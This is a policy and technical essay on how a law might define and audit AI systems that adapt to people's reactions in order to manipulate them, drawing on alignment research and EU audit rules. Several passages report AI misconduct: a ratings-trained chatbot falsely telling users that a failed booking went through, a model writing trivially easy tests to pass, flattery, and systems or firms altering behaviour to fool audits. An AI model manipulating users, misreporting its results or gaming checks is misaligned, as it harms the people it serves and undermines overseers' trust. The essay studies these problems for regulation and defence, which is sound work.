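It is debatable whether an ordinary chatbot has a feedback loop, even though measurement and adaptation look like the simplest parts to define. Worley (2024), in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, called a system closed-loop if its outputs return to it as inputs. Worley wanted to restrict AI that can change its own behaviour without a human in the loop, to lower the risk of a catastrophe rather than to protect shoppers.

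Two of the problems the post lists with its own proposal also apply to consumer law. A language model can look open-loop because its parameters never change, yet still adapt through its memory or the text of the conversation. Two open-loop systems can also form a closed loop together. If one company recorded how customers react and sold the profiles, and another wrote a fixed script for each profile, each could say that it ran no loop.

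In a comment on the post, Jordan Reynolds objected that feeding a chatbot its own output makes it *autoregressive*, not closed-loop. An autoregressive chatbot produces new text from the text so far. In a closed loop, Reynolds argued, something must evaluate how well the output served an objective, and that evaluation must go back into the system.

This is a good description of a chatbot writing a story, which rereads its earlier paragraphs to keep the plot consistent and doesn't respond to anyone's reactions. The shopping assistant is different because the customer's messages are not its own output. When she writes that $280 is more than she had in mind, she is evaluating the pitch, and the assistant has instructions to make the sale. But no component calculates a score, so a company could use Reynolds's definition to argue that the assistant has no loop. A statute would be harder to avoid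 if it defined the loop as behaviour in which the system's replies vary with the person's reactions in ways that bring the objective closer.

Reynolds also pointed out that factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and that engineers limit how far and how fast such systems may adjust. The equivalent for a sales agent would be a cap on persistence instead of a ban, such as allowing one new argument after a refusal.

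The law would also have to treat an AI product and its retraining as one system, because a company that retrains its assistant every few weeks could truthfully say that each version it releases is fixed. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences. The paper explains that a finished thermostat fails this test, because it would carry on as before if someone installed a stronger heater. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater, so the thermostat *together with its design process* passes. The same is true of most trained AI systems.

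### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Good and bad uses both involve measuring and adapting, so the other elements have to tell them apart. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The paper mainly concerns systems that learn to manipulate people without anyone planning it.

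A system has an *incentive* to do something if doing it raises its reward during training. An incentive alone doesn't prove manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. But the incentive is the part of manipulation that a developer can change most directly, and it corresponds to the objective in a legal definition. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots, defines manipulation partly by whether the influence mainly serves the system's or designer's objectives instead of the user's reflective interests.

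If the ban covers only loops that pursue an objective the user didn't choose, the navigation system and the maths tutor remain legal. A company could get around this condition by writing a vague objective into its terms of service, such as helping customers "discover products they'll love", and then using purchases as the measure of success. The law could prevent this by requiring users to choose a specific objective separately from accepting the terms.

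People also change their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. A law could settle the conflict by giving priority to her latest instruction. But an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might have learned to soothe her worries about her health because a relaxed Alice is easier to please, in which case her latest instruction would be partly a result of the assistant's influence.

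Carroll and colleagues say a system has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. This excludes flukes, such as a manipulative reply that a system produces once while trying things at random. But there is no agreed way to measure intent, and a language model's picture of the world is hard to inspect. Krook suggests imputing intent from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. Foreseeability seems the safest choice for a statute, because a company could escape a test based on what it knew by not checking what its system had learned.

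*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They say someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* gives guilt trips as a counterexample. A user can see that a companion chatbot is pressuring her to stay and still feel too guilty to leave. A ban that covered only concealed influence would miss that chatbot, and any company could avoid the ban by adding a line of disclosure.

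It is also unclear what people must be unaware of for there to be concealment. Like Cheong's broad definition of manipulation, a rule that counted ignorance of a chatbot's training as concealment would cover almost every chatbot. Limiting concealment to the chatbot's objective is more practical, because anyone can understand a disclosure such as "this assistant earns money when you buy".

A test based on *harm* excludes welcome influence but requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Hidden objectives can also be beneficial. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), researchers gave chatbots secret aims, some harmful and some beneficial, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. They set up versions with and without personalisation. They told even the harmful chatbot without personalisation to vary its approach and to answer any alternative the user suggested by explaining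 why the option it was promoting was better. A ban on personalised manipulation could therefore miss a chatbot that hides its aim and responds to every objection.

Since guilt trips are open and some hidden aims do no damage, the definition works better if either concealment or likely harm is enough. It might read:

*A business may not train or operate a system that uses people's measured reactions to choose how to influence them towards an objective they did not choose, if it conceals that objective or if the influence is likely to harm them.*

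The word "train" covers scripts that a company developed from earlier customers' reactions and now uses unchanged. "A business" would need to include companies acting together; otherwise the ban would cover neither the seller of profiles nor the writer of scripts.

### Drawing the incentive

Computer scientists have a formal way to tell whether a system stands to gain from changing a person. A *causal influence diagram* shows a system's decisions, its rewards and the other things that matter, with arrows from causes to effects. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of an algorithm that chooses posts and earns a reward for clicks. Part of the diagram is:

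posts shown → user's later opinions → clicks

The algorithm can gain clicks by changing the user's opinions, perhaps by making her angry, because it may be easier to predict what an emotional person will click on. Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*. Formally, a system has one over a variable X if

E[U with X as if the decision were d] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the system's total reward when it makes the best possible decisions, and E is the average. On the left side, the system shows the same posts, but the user's opinions X change as though she had seen some other posts, d. If that changes the average reward, changing her opinions is a way of earning reward.

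Everitt and colleagues proved that, for a system making a single decision, the diagram alone shows whether such an incentive is possible. It is possible if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the person's state, to the reward. This test doesn't require sales figures, so it can be used before a product is released. But the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and whoever draws it must already know what causes what.

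One proposed solution is to change the algorithm's reward. A separate model predicts whether the user, as she was at the start, would have clicked on each post, and the algorithm is rewarded for those predicted clicks. Changing her opinions then no longer increases the reward, though showing her posts she already likes still does. The prediction must exclude the effects of earlier posts on her, or the algorithm could again increase its reward by changing her opinions.

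The path has a serious weakness as a legal test, because it shows that a system benefits from influencing someone but not whether the influence is wrong. A maths tutor's diagram runs from the exercise, through the pupil's understanding, to her test score, so the tutor has an incentive to change her understanding. Carroll and colleagues (2023) make the same point and add that such a system would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. An honest salesperson's diagram has the same structure.

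The absence of a path is more useful to a court. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. A company that could show there was no such path would have a good defence against the charge that its system intentionally manipulated people.

The method is still at an early stage for language models. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that applied these diagrams to them. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), language-model agents draw such diagrams of their tasks and consult them before acting. This may make an agent more careful, but its diagram of a task isn't evidence of what its training rewarded.

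### How sales training can produce worry

Suppose a company trains a sales chatbot for two-turn conversations. Giving customers plain facts about a vacuum cleaner produces ten sales per 100 users at each turn. Making them worry, for instance about what lives in their carpets, produces five at the first turn and 30 at the second.

| Plan | Sales at turn one | Sales at turn two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
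| Inform at both turns | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Stoke worry, then sell | 5 | 30 | 35 |

If training counts only the sales made at the current turn, informing customers scores 10 and stoking worry scores 5, so the chatbot learns to inform. If training counts both turns, informing scores 20 and stoking worry scores 35, so it learns to stoke worry. The developers changed only the *horizon*, which is how far ahead the training counts rewards, and nobody wrote an instruction to frighten customers.

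The worry plan doesn't need a sensor either. The chatbot can send every customer the same two messages in the same order without reading the replies, so a ban on live adaptation wouldn't cover it.

A legal limit on the horizon could sometimes favour worrying customers over informing them. Suppose that worry produced 15 sales at once but only two at the next turn, because customers felt tricked. Training on one turn would now favour worry, by 15 sales to ten, while training on both turns would favour informing, by 20 to 17. Carroll and colleagues describe the same pattern in their 2024 paper with clickbait, which gets a click today but reduces the reader's trust in the site. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

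They conclude that no choice of time horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A longer horizon gives slow forms of influence time to work and be rewarded, while a shorter one hides their long-term harms. A limit on the horizon would also be easy to avoid. According to the 2023 paper, a company may train on short-term results and still favour long-term manipulation by repeatedly retraining and adjusting the system, for example by keeping whichever version earns the most over a year.

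*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more careful way to shorten the horizon. The method rewards the system for one step at a time, but the reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must judge without seeing the outcome. In one test, a language model wrote checks for software and then wrote the software. Ordinary training taught it to write checks that were trivially easy to pass, and MONA prevented this.

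A sales chatbot trained this way would learn to make customers worry for the sake of later profit only if the overseer approved of the tactic. The method wouldn't stop a company that wanted frightened customers, but someone would have had to approve the tactic or write a standard that allowed it, and a regulator could look for a record of that decision. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method can't fix problems that arise within a single step, such as flattery. They don't recommend it for today's systems because it may also prevent a system from learning good strategies that its overseers don't understand.

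### Removing the reward for changing people

Another approach keeps the long horizon and removes only the incentive to cause worry. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call something *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be and easy to do damage by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They train the system on the reward it would have earned if the delicate thing had developed as it would by default.

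They illustrate this with a simulated agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth ten points and the long path is worth one, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The modified agent calculates its reward as if the person stayed put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the modified agent takes the short path. It can respond to the person's position but has no incentive to change it.

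In the sales example, the customers' worry is the delicate thing. The training would count second-turn sales as if customers had stayed calm, in which case 10 in 100 would buy. Stoking worry would then count for 5 + 10 = 15 sales, fewer than the 20 from informing. The chatbot could still suggest a better filter to someone who arrived worried about dust.

The legislator's problem is then what to put on the list of delicate things. If the list includes everything a customer believes, a chatbot gets no reward for a sale it makes by honestly telling her how long the guarantee lasts. If the list includes fear but not beliefs, a chatbot can still be rewarded for a sale it makes through a false claim about stock. Whoever writes the list has to decide which ways of making a sale are fair, a long-standing question about the limits of persuasion.

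Experiments alone can establish the reward a system would have earned without the delicate path only for effects over a single step. For longer effects, developers have to add assumptions or rely on simulations. Removing the incentive also doesn't remove side effects. In a simulated news service, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without making recommendations noticeably less accurate. But some drift occurred even when the service picked articles at random, because the researchers had assumed that people grow more interested in whatever they see.

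### Penalising unusual changes in preferences

A developer can also measure how far a system shifts people's preferences and penalise it for shifting them too far. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before its release.

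They then use two standards for acceptable change: the preferences people had at the start, and the "natural" ones they would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. A recommender does well if people would have valued its choices under both of these, as well as under the preferences it gave them. The penalised version in the table learned to score well on all three sets of preferences.

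| Recommender in the simulation | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks many steps ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks many steps ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender was the most engaging, but it moved people so far that their earlier selves would have got nothing from its choices. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and largely solved this problem. The short-sighted recommender moved people in the same direction, but less far.

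The researchers used simulated users and designed the simulation so that a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to manipulate them. The experiment shows that the method can work, but not how much real recommenders change people. Random recommendations are also an odd stand-in for life without the product. The measure would flag a student who came to love chemistry through a good video service. Carroll and colleagues warn that it may penalise harmless systems, and they suggest that large deviations should prompt further investigation. That would suit a regulator better than an automatic ban.

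In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards in search of a better one, but each either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious. One of their own proposals allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person, before and after any change, would consider themselves at least as well off as without the system. Despite its appeal as a legal rule, this would require a quit-smoking coach to do nothing, because the version of the smoker that badly wants a cigarette would reject the coach.

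### Eight products under the definition

The proposed wording gives clear answers for some products and leaves others to the evidence.

| Product | Uses people's reactions to influence them? | Objective they didn't choose? | Concealed, or likely to harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it measures a room | – | – | Allowed |
| Maths tutor | Yes | No, if it aims at learning | Unlikely | Allowed |
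| Stop-smoking coach | Yes | No | Unlikely | Allowed |
| Video feed that maximises viewing time | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Unclear |
| Sign-up page chosen by A/B test | Yes, during the test | Yes | Not if the price and terms are plain | Usually allowed |
| Companion with memory | Yes | Yes, if it aims to keep users subscribed | Often, if so | Depends on its objective |
| Sponsored shopping assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it hides the sponsor | Banned if the sponsor is hidden |
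| Chatbot trained on user ratings | Yes, during training | Disputed | Possibly, for some users | Unclear |

The definition also allows a chatbot that tries to persuade a man to keep taking his antibiotics. He didn't choose its objective, but the chatbot discloses it and is unlikely to harm him.

Most cases involving the sponsored assistant depend on disclosure. Once the assistant names the manufacturer that pays for it, it may keep adapting its pitch unless harm is likely. Rosenberg's January 2026 wording would forbid the adaptation even after disclosure. Someone who thinks an adaptive sales pitch is wrong even when the customer knows about it needs a per se ban, and has to accept that it will also cover some useful products.

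The maths tutor and the companion show that whether a loop is forbidden depends heavily on its objective. Two tutors could use the same software and ask the same questions, but one company might train its tutor to raise test scores and the other to increase minutes spent in the app. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a human fitness coach who may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. The definition would allow an AI coach to do the same, because the client chose the objective. A legislature that wanted to prevent the shaming would need a separate rule against it.

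Most viewers of the video feed know that the company wants them to keep watching, but few could say what the system maximises. If a court counts that general knowledge as knowing the system's objective, the case depends on harm, and the definition is little better than an effects test.

The chatbot trained on ratings is the hardest case. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users asked a chatbot to book tickets, and the booking tool failed. Users who heard about the failure tended to give bad ratings, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to go to New York given the weather. The users had chosen booking a trip as the objective, but the training rewarded the chatbot for good ratings.

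Approval may be the best available measure of what users want in most conversations, as the company could reply, but it is less reliable when users can't yet see the result. A traveller might give a thumbs-up when told she has a ticket, but a lower rating if she gets to the airport and finds she doesn't.

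## What technical audits could show

To enforce the proposed definition of a forbidden loop, a regulator would need evidence of each element: the use of people's reactions, an objective they didn't choose, and either concealment or likely harm. No single test covers all three. An outsider with test accounts can show that a chatbot behaves differently when a customer hesitates, but usually needs the company's help to find out why.

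| Audit | What the auditor needs | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | Ordinary user accounts | Use of reactions; what users are told |
| The same assistant with the sponsor on and off | Control over the assistant's instructions | Objective |
| Inspection of instructions, rewards and experiment logs | Internal documents | Objective; what the company could foresee |
| Tracing of user signals | Databases and training records | Use of reactions across sessions and in training |
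| Holdout groups of real users | Power to change what customers receive | Harm |

### Scripted accounts

In a scripted-account audit, auditors open accounts for artificial users, control their behaviour, and compare how the system treats them. For the shopping assistant, they could have two groups of artificial customers ask for a vacuum cleaner at around $200 in identical words. When the assistant recommends the $280 model, one group asks to hear more and the other says it costs more than they had in mind. The auditors then count how often the next reply to each group contains sales pressure, which they have to define beforehand, for example as an invented deadline or a warning that the customer will regret waiting.

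Chatbots vary their answers, so a few dozen conversations prove little. Suppose the assistant applies pressure in 10% of conversations with willing customers and 13% of those with hesitant ones. The number of conversations the auditors need in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87] / (0.13 − 0.10)² ≈ 1,770

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. The terms in square brackets account for random variation in the two groups. Because the formula squares the gap, smaller differences take many more conversations to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 20% would take about 200 conversations per group, while distinguishing 10% from 11% would take about 14,700.

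Auditors can use software to hold thousands of conversations cheaply, but the conversations also have to be independent. If the assistant remembers its customers, auditors learn less from ten conversations on one account than from ten on separate accounts. They may therefore need thousands of accounts, which the company's defences against bots might block. They should also choose their main comparison in advance. If they tested for 20 unrelated kinds of pressure at the 5% level, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

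This test works best for the fast loop. For the medium loop, auditors could reuse the same accounts weeks later and check whether those that had responded to a guarantee are now told about guarantees first. Auditors can learn little about the slow loop from scripted accounts, because they can compare the assistant before and after retraining but can't tell what caused a change.

Simulated users may also react differently from people. A script that objects once and then gives in can't show what the assistant does after a third refusal. A language model can play the user more flexibly, but it has no money at stake and may be easier or harder to persuade than a person. Auditors also need to choose which users to simulate, since Williams and colleagues' models manipulated only the few simulated users who were susceptible. If the assistant pressures only people who mention debts, auditors whose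 simulated users never mention debts will miss the pressure, however many conversations they run.

Even a clear audit result proves only that the assistant responds to a customer's reactions. A helpful assistant would also respond to a customer's hesitation, for instance by showing her something cheaper.

### Cen and Shah's counterfactual test

A general version of this audit exists for social media feeds. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, consider rules of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly under inputs x and x′". For example, two users who differ only in their politics should see similar medical advice about COVID-19. The auditor needs only *black-box access*, the ability to give the algorithm inputs and observe the outputs. The users can be hypothetical, so the auditor doesn't need anyone's personal data.

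The difficulty is deciding how similar two feeds must be. Cen and Shah base the answer on people's decisions, because feeds would hardly need regulating if they didn't influence decisions. A platform complies if nobody could confidently tell, from the decisions of two otherwise identical users, that the algorithm had received different inputs. The auditor can test this without observing any decisions, because the inputs affect them only through the posts:

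inputs → settings that generate the feed → posts shown → decisions

If the posts don't reveal a difference in the settings, the decisions can't reveal one either. The auditor therefore estimates the settings from two feeds of m posts each. With a single setting θ, the platform fails if

(θ − θ′)² × I(θ) ≥ (2/m) × c

I(θ), the Fisher information, measures how precisely the setting can be estimated from the posts. The auditor chooses the cut-off c to limit false alarms, which is 3.84 for a 5% false-alarm rate. If θ is the shopping assistant's rate of sales pressure and each conversation counts as one post, an audit of 1,770 conversations per group would flag an observed difference of about two percentage points or more. If the true difference were three points, about one audit in five would miss it by chance.

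Cen and Shah limit false alarms so that auditors don't spend money investigating or suing a platform on weak evidence, which means some violations will pass the audit. Their guarantee holds only approximately, for large numbers of posts, and assumes that the algorithm draws each post independently from the same distribution. Replies in a conversation depend on what came before, so the example counts whole conversations.

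The main obstacle to using the test on chatbots is the word "similarly". A rule that the assistant must treat willing and hesitant customers alike in every respect would forbid it from adapting to what they say. The rule would have to specify what must stay the same, such as how often the assistant pressures customers to buy, and let the assistant change the products and prices it suggests.

Cen and Shah show that platforms can sometimes pass the test with little harm to their own goals, particularly by showing more varied content. Because the test doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, auditors can also repeat it after every update. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022), which develops a similar method for comparing pairs of users, makes the same point about algorithms that change over time.

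### Benchmarks for dark patterns

Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions, so anyone can use them to compare many chatbots. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, put 660 prompts to 14 language models. They looked for six kinds of behaviour:

- favouring the developer's own products
- cultivating a friendship to retain the user
- flattery
- posing as a person
- producing harmful content
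- changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it

Three of the tested models also judged the answers. On average, they found the behaviour in question in 48% of cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. Changed meanings were the most common, at 79%, and flattery was the least common, at 13%.

Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke the behaviour, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. The judging also wasn't entirely neutral, because Google's Gemini rated its own family of models less harshly for favouring Google's products than the other two judges did.

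All 14 models are now old, but a more lasting limit is that each test consists of one prompt and one answer, so the model has no user reaction to adapt to. A benchmark of this kind can show that a model favours its maker's products, but not that it runs a feedback loop. Kran and colleagues also couldn't test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, which would probably contain any sponsor's objective.

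Later tests use longer conversations. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), researchers altered language models to make them behave harmfully, then ran 116 conversations of 20 turns each. The altered models' safety scores fell significantly after the second turn, while the unaltered model's scores stayed high. This supports testing whole conversations, but it is not evidence about commercial products, because the researchers made the models harmful.

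*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a testbed that measures what people do. Participants plan a trip over 15 turns or research a presentation over 13. Each task contains five planned dark patterns, and after each one the participant makes a choice, such as picking one of two brands or accepting a suggestion. The researchers added neutral choices so that participants wouldn't associate every decision with manipulation. The chatbot wrote its replies live and could depart from the plan, so the researchers checked whether each dark pattern had appeared.

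Auditors could use this design for the shopping assistant by giving people a choice to make after each pitch. They would then learn both how often the pressure occurred and whether it changed people's decisions.

### Switching the sponsor off

If auditors can control the assistant's instructions, they can test whether its response to hesitation serves the sponsor. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a benchmark of manipulative web pages aimed at AI agents, includes control pages without the manipulation so that researchers can compare the two. Auditors could similarly run the same scripted customers with the sponsor's instructions and without them. They might get these invented results:

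| Replies that push the $280 vacuum cleaner | Willing customer | Hesitant customer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor off | 8% | 5% | −3 points |
| Sponsor on | 12% | 30% | +18 points |

When the customer hesitates, the assistant backs off if it has no sponsor but pushes harder if it has one. The 21-point difference between these two changes is the part of its reaction caused by the sponsor's instructions. Auditors can use this comparison to distinguish a loop that works for the sponsor from ordinary helpfulness, which they can't do with scripted accounts alone.

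The comparison needs more data because it has four groups. To detect a three-point difference between the changes, with rates again around 10%, the auditors would need about 3,340 conversations in each group, or about 13,360 in total, which is almost four times the total for the simpler test.

Salvi and colleagues made a similar comparison in their e-book experiment, instructing one chatbot to persuade and another to stay neutral. They wrote the instructions themselves, but auditors of a commercial assistant depend on the company for both versions. The auditors should therefore run the same scripts through ordinary accounts to check that the version with the sponsor behaves like the one customers use.

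Deleting the instructions also doesn't undo training. If the company has retrained the assistant on completed sales, the model may keep pushing the sponsor's machine after the instructions are gone, and the auditors would wrongly conclude that the sponsor made little difference. To measure the slow loop, they would need a second model trained the same way but without rewarding sales. For a large model, that could be very expensive.

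### Instructions, rewards and logs

Internal documents can reveal an assistant's objective more directly than any number of conversations with it. For example, its instructions may state outright that it should sell one manufacturer's products where possible. Reward definitions show what the company counted as success in training and over what time span. The training data shows whether the company trained the model on past sales conversations.

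Experiment logs are especially useful for the slow loop because they record which versions the company tried and why it released one of them. Suppose a log shows that a new version sold 4% more vacuum cleaners but led to 20% more returns, and that the company launched it anyway. It would then be hard for the company to claim that it couldn't have foreseen customers' dissatisfaction.

But these documents show what the company asked for, which may differ from what the model learned. An inspector who read in early 2025 that OpenAI was adding thumbs-up clicks to its training rewards might have seen nothing wrong, since companies routinely ask customers whether they are satisfied. The flattery appeared only in the model's behaviour, so inspection works best alongside tests of the assistant's conversations.

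The documents may also be missing. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that AI developers often keep incomplete records and lack effective logging, partly because they regard documentation as slow and optional. The AI Act requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, but a text-based shopping assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

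A company's own auditors can see the most, but outsiders have little reason to trust them because companies rarely publish their findings. Independent auditors are more credible, but Verma and colleagues point out that if they start work only after release, some harm may already have spread.

### Following a signal through the system

Auditors can also trace what happens to a customer's reaction after the conversation ends. They could create a test customer who buys only when the assistant mentions a guarantee. They would then look for signs of this pattern in the platform's customer profiles, in the text it gives the model before the next conversation, and in the records it uses for training.

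Finding the note doesn't prove that the assistant uses it. To test whether it does, the auditors could replace it with another customer's note and repeat the conversation. If the assistant now opens with technical performance instead of the guarantee, the note affects the pitch and the medium loop is working.

This audit works well for rules that restrict data regardless of its purpose, such as the New York and California laws on feeds and Rosenberg's proposed ban on storing records of how individuals respond to persuasion.

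The same information can travel by several routes, so an auditor who finds no note about guarantees must also check the stored transcripts. Auditors can show that a conversation entered the training set, but one conversation among millions changes a model too little for them to isolate its effect. To measure what a whole category of records contributes, they would have to train the model with and without it.

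### Holdout groups of real users

None of these tests shows whether customers are worse off. To find out, the company could randomly give a small share of them, called a *holdout group*, a version of the assistant that doesn't adapt its pitch. Since the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, adaptation is the likely cause if customers with the adaptive version spend more, return more products or regret more purchases a month later.

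Money is a noisy measure because people's spending varies so much. Suppose monthly spending has a standard deviation of $80 and auditors want to detect an average increase of $2. They need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (80 / 2)² ≈ 25,100

customers in each group. Auditors could hardly recruit that many people, but a large shop could assign them in a day.

An average can also hide a susceptible minority like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulations. An average increase of $2 could mean that every customer spends $2 more, or that 2% of customers spend $100 more and the rest spend the same as before. The auditors would have to separately examine groups such as people in debt, which requires an even larger experiment.

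The holdout's design determines which loop it tests. If its members receive a fixed pitch that the company refined on earlier customers, the experiment measures only the fast loop, because the slow loop affects both groups. Measuring the slow loop would require keeping some customers on a model the company had never trained on sales.

Holdouts provide the strongest evidence of harm, but they also require the most cooperation from companies. But companies already run A/B tests for their own purposes, so a regulator could begin by asking for the results.

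### Audits and data access under the DSA

EU law already gives some outsiders this kind of access. Articles 37 and 40 of the DSA apply to very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so neither article would cover a small company's shopping assistant.

Article 37 requires these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. The company must give auditors access to its data, staff, premises and testing environments. Auditors can run tests in simulations or on the live service, including by scraping it or trying to provoke bad behaviour.

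The rules mention chat functions based on large language models and suggest that auditors sample the different groups of users that personalisation creates. This makes sense for feedback loops, because auditors would learn little about other groups from thousands of conversations with one type of user.

These audits have two limitations as a way of enforcing a ban. First, the company chooses and pays its auditor, although the rules exclude firms with conflicts of interest, and the auditor's criteria draw on the company's own benchmarks. Second, the audit checks compliance with the DSA, which doesn't forbid persuasive loops, so an auditor could find one and still give the company a positive report.

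Article 40 gives regulators and researchers access to data. Regulators can make a company explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, according to the text on Prighter. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes for researchers. They can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data, or apply to a national regulator for access to internal data as "vetted researchers".

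An investigation of feedback loops would need a company's internal data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) lists users' engagement histories, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of A/B tests as examples of such data. The regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a request, and can extend this if it gives reasons. The company's commercial interests may lead to stricter security conditions, but they don't automatically entitle it to refuse.

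Researchers can use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to minors, mental well-being or elections, and the measures against them. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that the researchers can be based anywhere. A chatbot that pressured thousands of people in distress might count as a systemic risk, but an $80 overspend on a vacuum cleaner almost certainly wouldn't. Article 40 lets vetted researchers read the results of an old experiment, but it doesn't let them change the system, for example by switching off a sponsor or creating a holdout group.

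The first audit of ChatGPT will test how far these rules reach, but the report may not be ready until January 2028. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties that came with ChatGPT's designation on 31 August 2026. The first audit period starts at about the same time, and the report can take a year.

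It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, although most people mainly use it to chat. They argue that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Either way, OpenAI will have to assess its advertising system and publish a searchable record of its ads. Auditors may therefore examine the feedback loop that selects ads before the one that shapes conversations.

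Experience with the two articles is still limited. Before the DSA, researchers depended on companies' voluntary schemes for data, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that platforms have recently restricted access further, to stop rival AI developers from training on their data. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe an early use of the new route, an investigation by the research group AlgorithmWatch into whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites.

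Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues are less encouraging about the audits in *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), writing that the DSA does not specify how companies and auditors should assess many risks, and that the work is expensive and hard to scale. They also note that the Commission has fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. The fine shows that the Commission will enforce the right to data, but researchers had to do without the data in the meantime.

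### Audits designed to resist deception

An audit result can go out of date quickly. Kran and colleagues reported in March 2025 that GPT-4o flattered users in 16% of the relevant cases. The next month, OpenAI released the flattering update under the same model name. A law could require a new test after each significant change, but this would work only if the company reported its changes. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study of polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

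Companies and models may also behave differently when they can detect a test. For example, according to a Reuters report that Godinot and colleagues cite, Meta found out which search terms Japanese regulators were using to look for scam advertisements in its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw fewer scam advertisements than a systematic check would have found.

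A company may need to change only a few answers to cheat an audit. Godinot and colleagues study systems that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether to approve a loan, and measure the gap between two groups' rates of "yes". In an audit with 200 people in each group, a company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers.

The same arithmetic works for the shopping assistant. Here the groups are willing and hesitant customers, and "yes" means that a reply contains sales pressure. To erase a three-point gap in an audit with 1,770 conversations per group, the company would have to alter 54 of the 3,540 replies.

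Their solution is to hide the auditor's questions among many others:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of possible questions.
2. The company answers all of them and commits to its answers.
3. The auditor retrieves a random part of the answers with an encryption method called *private information retrieval*, which prevents the company from learning which ones the auditor has read.

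The company can no longer correct only the answers that count. To be reasonably sure of passing, it has to falsify answers throughout the larger set. The auditor can catch it with *canaries*, which are questions whose true answers the auditor already knows, for example from using the public product. If the company alters m of n answers, and the auditor has k canaries that each go unrecognised with probability q, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

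1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

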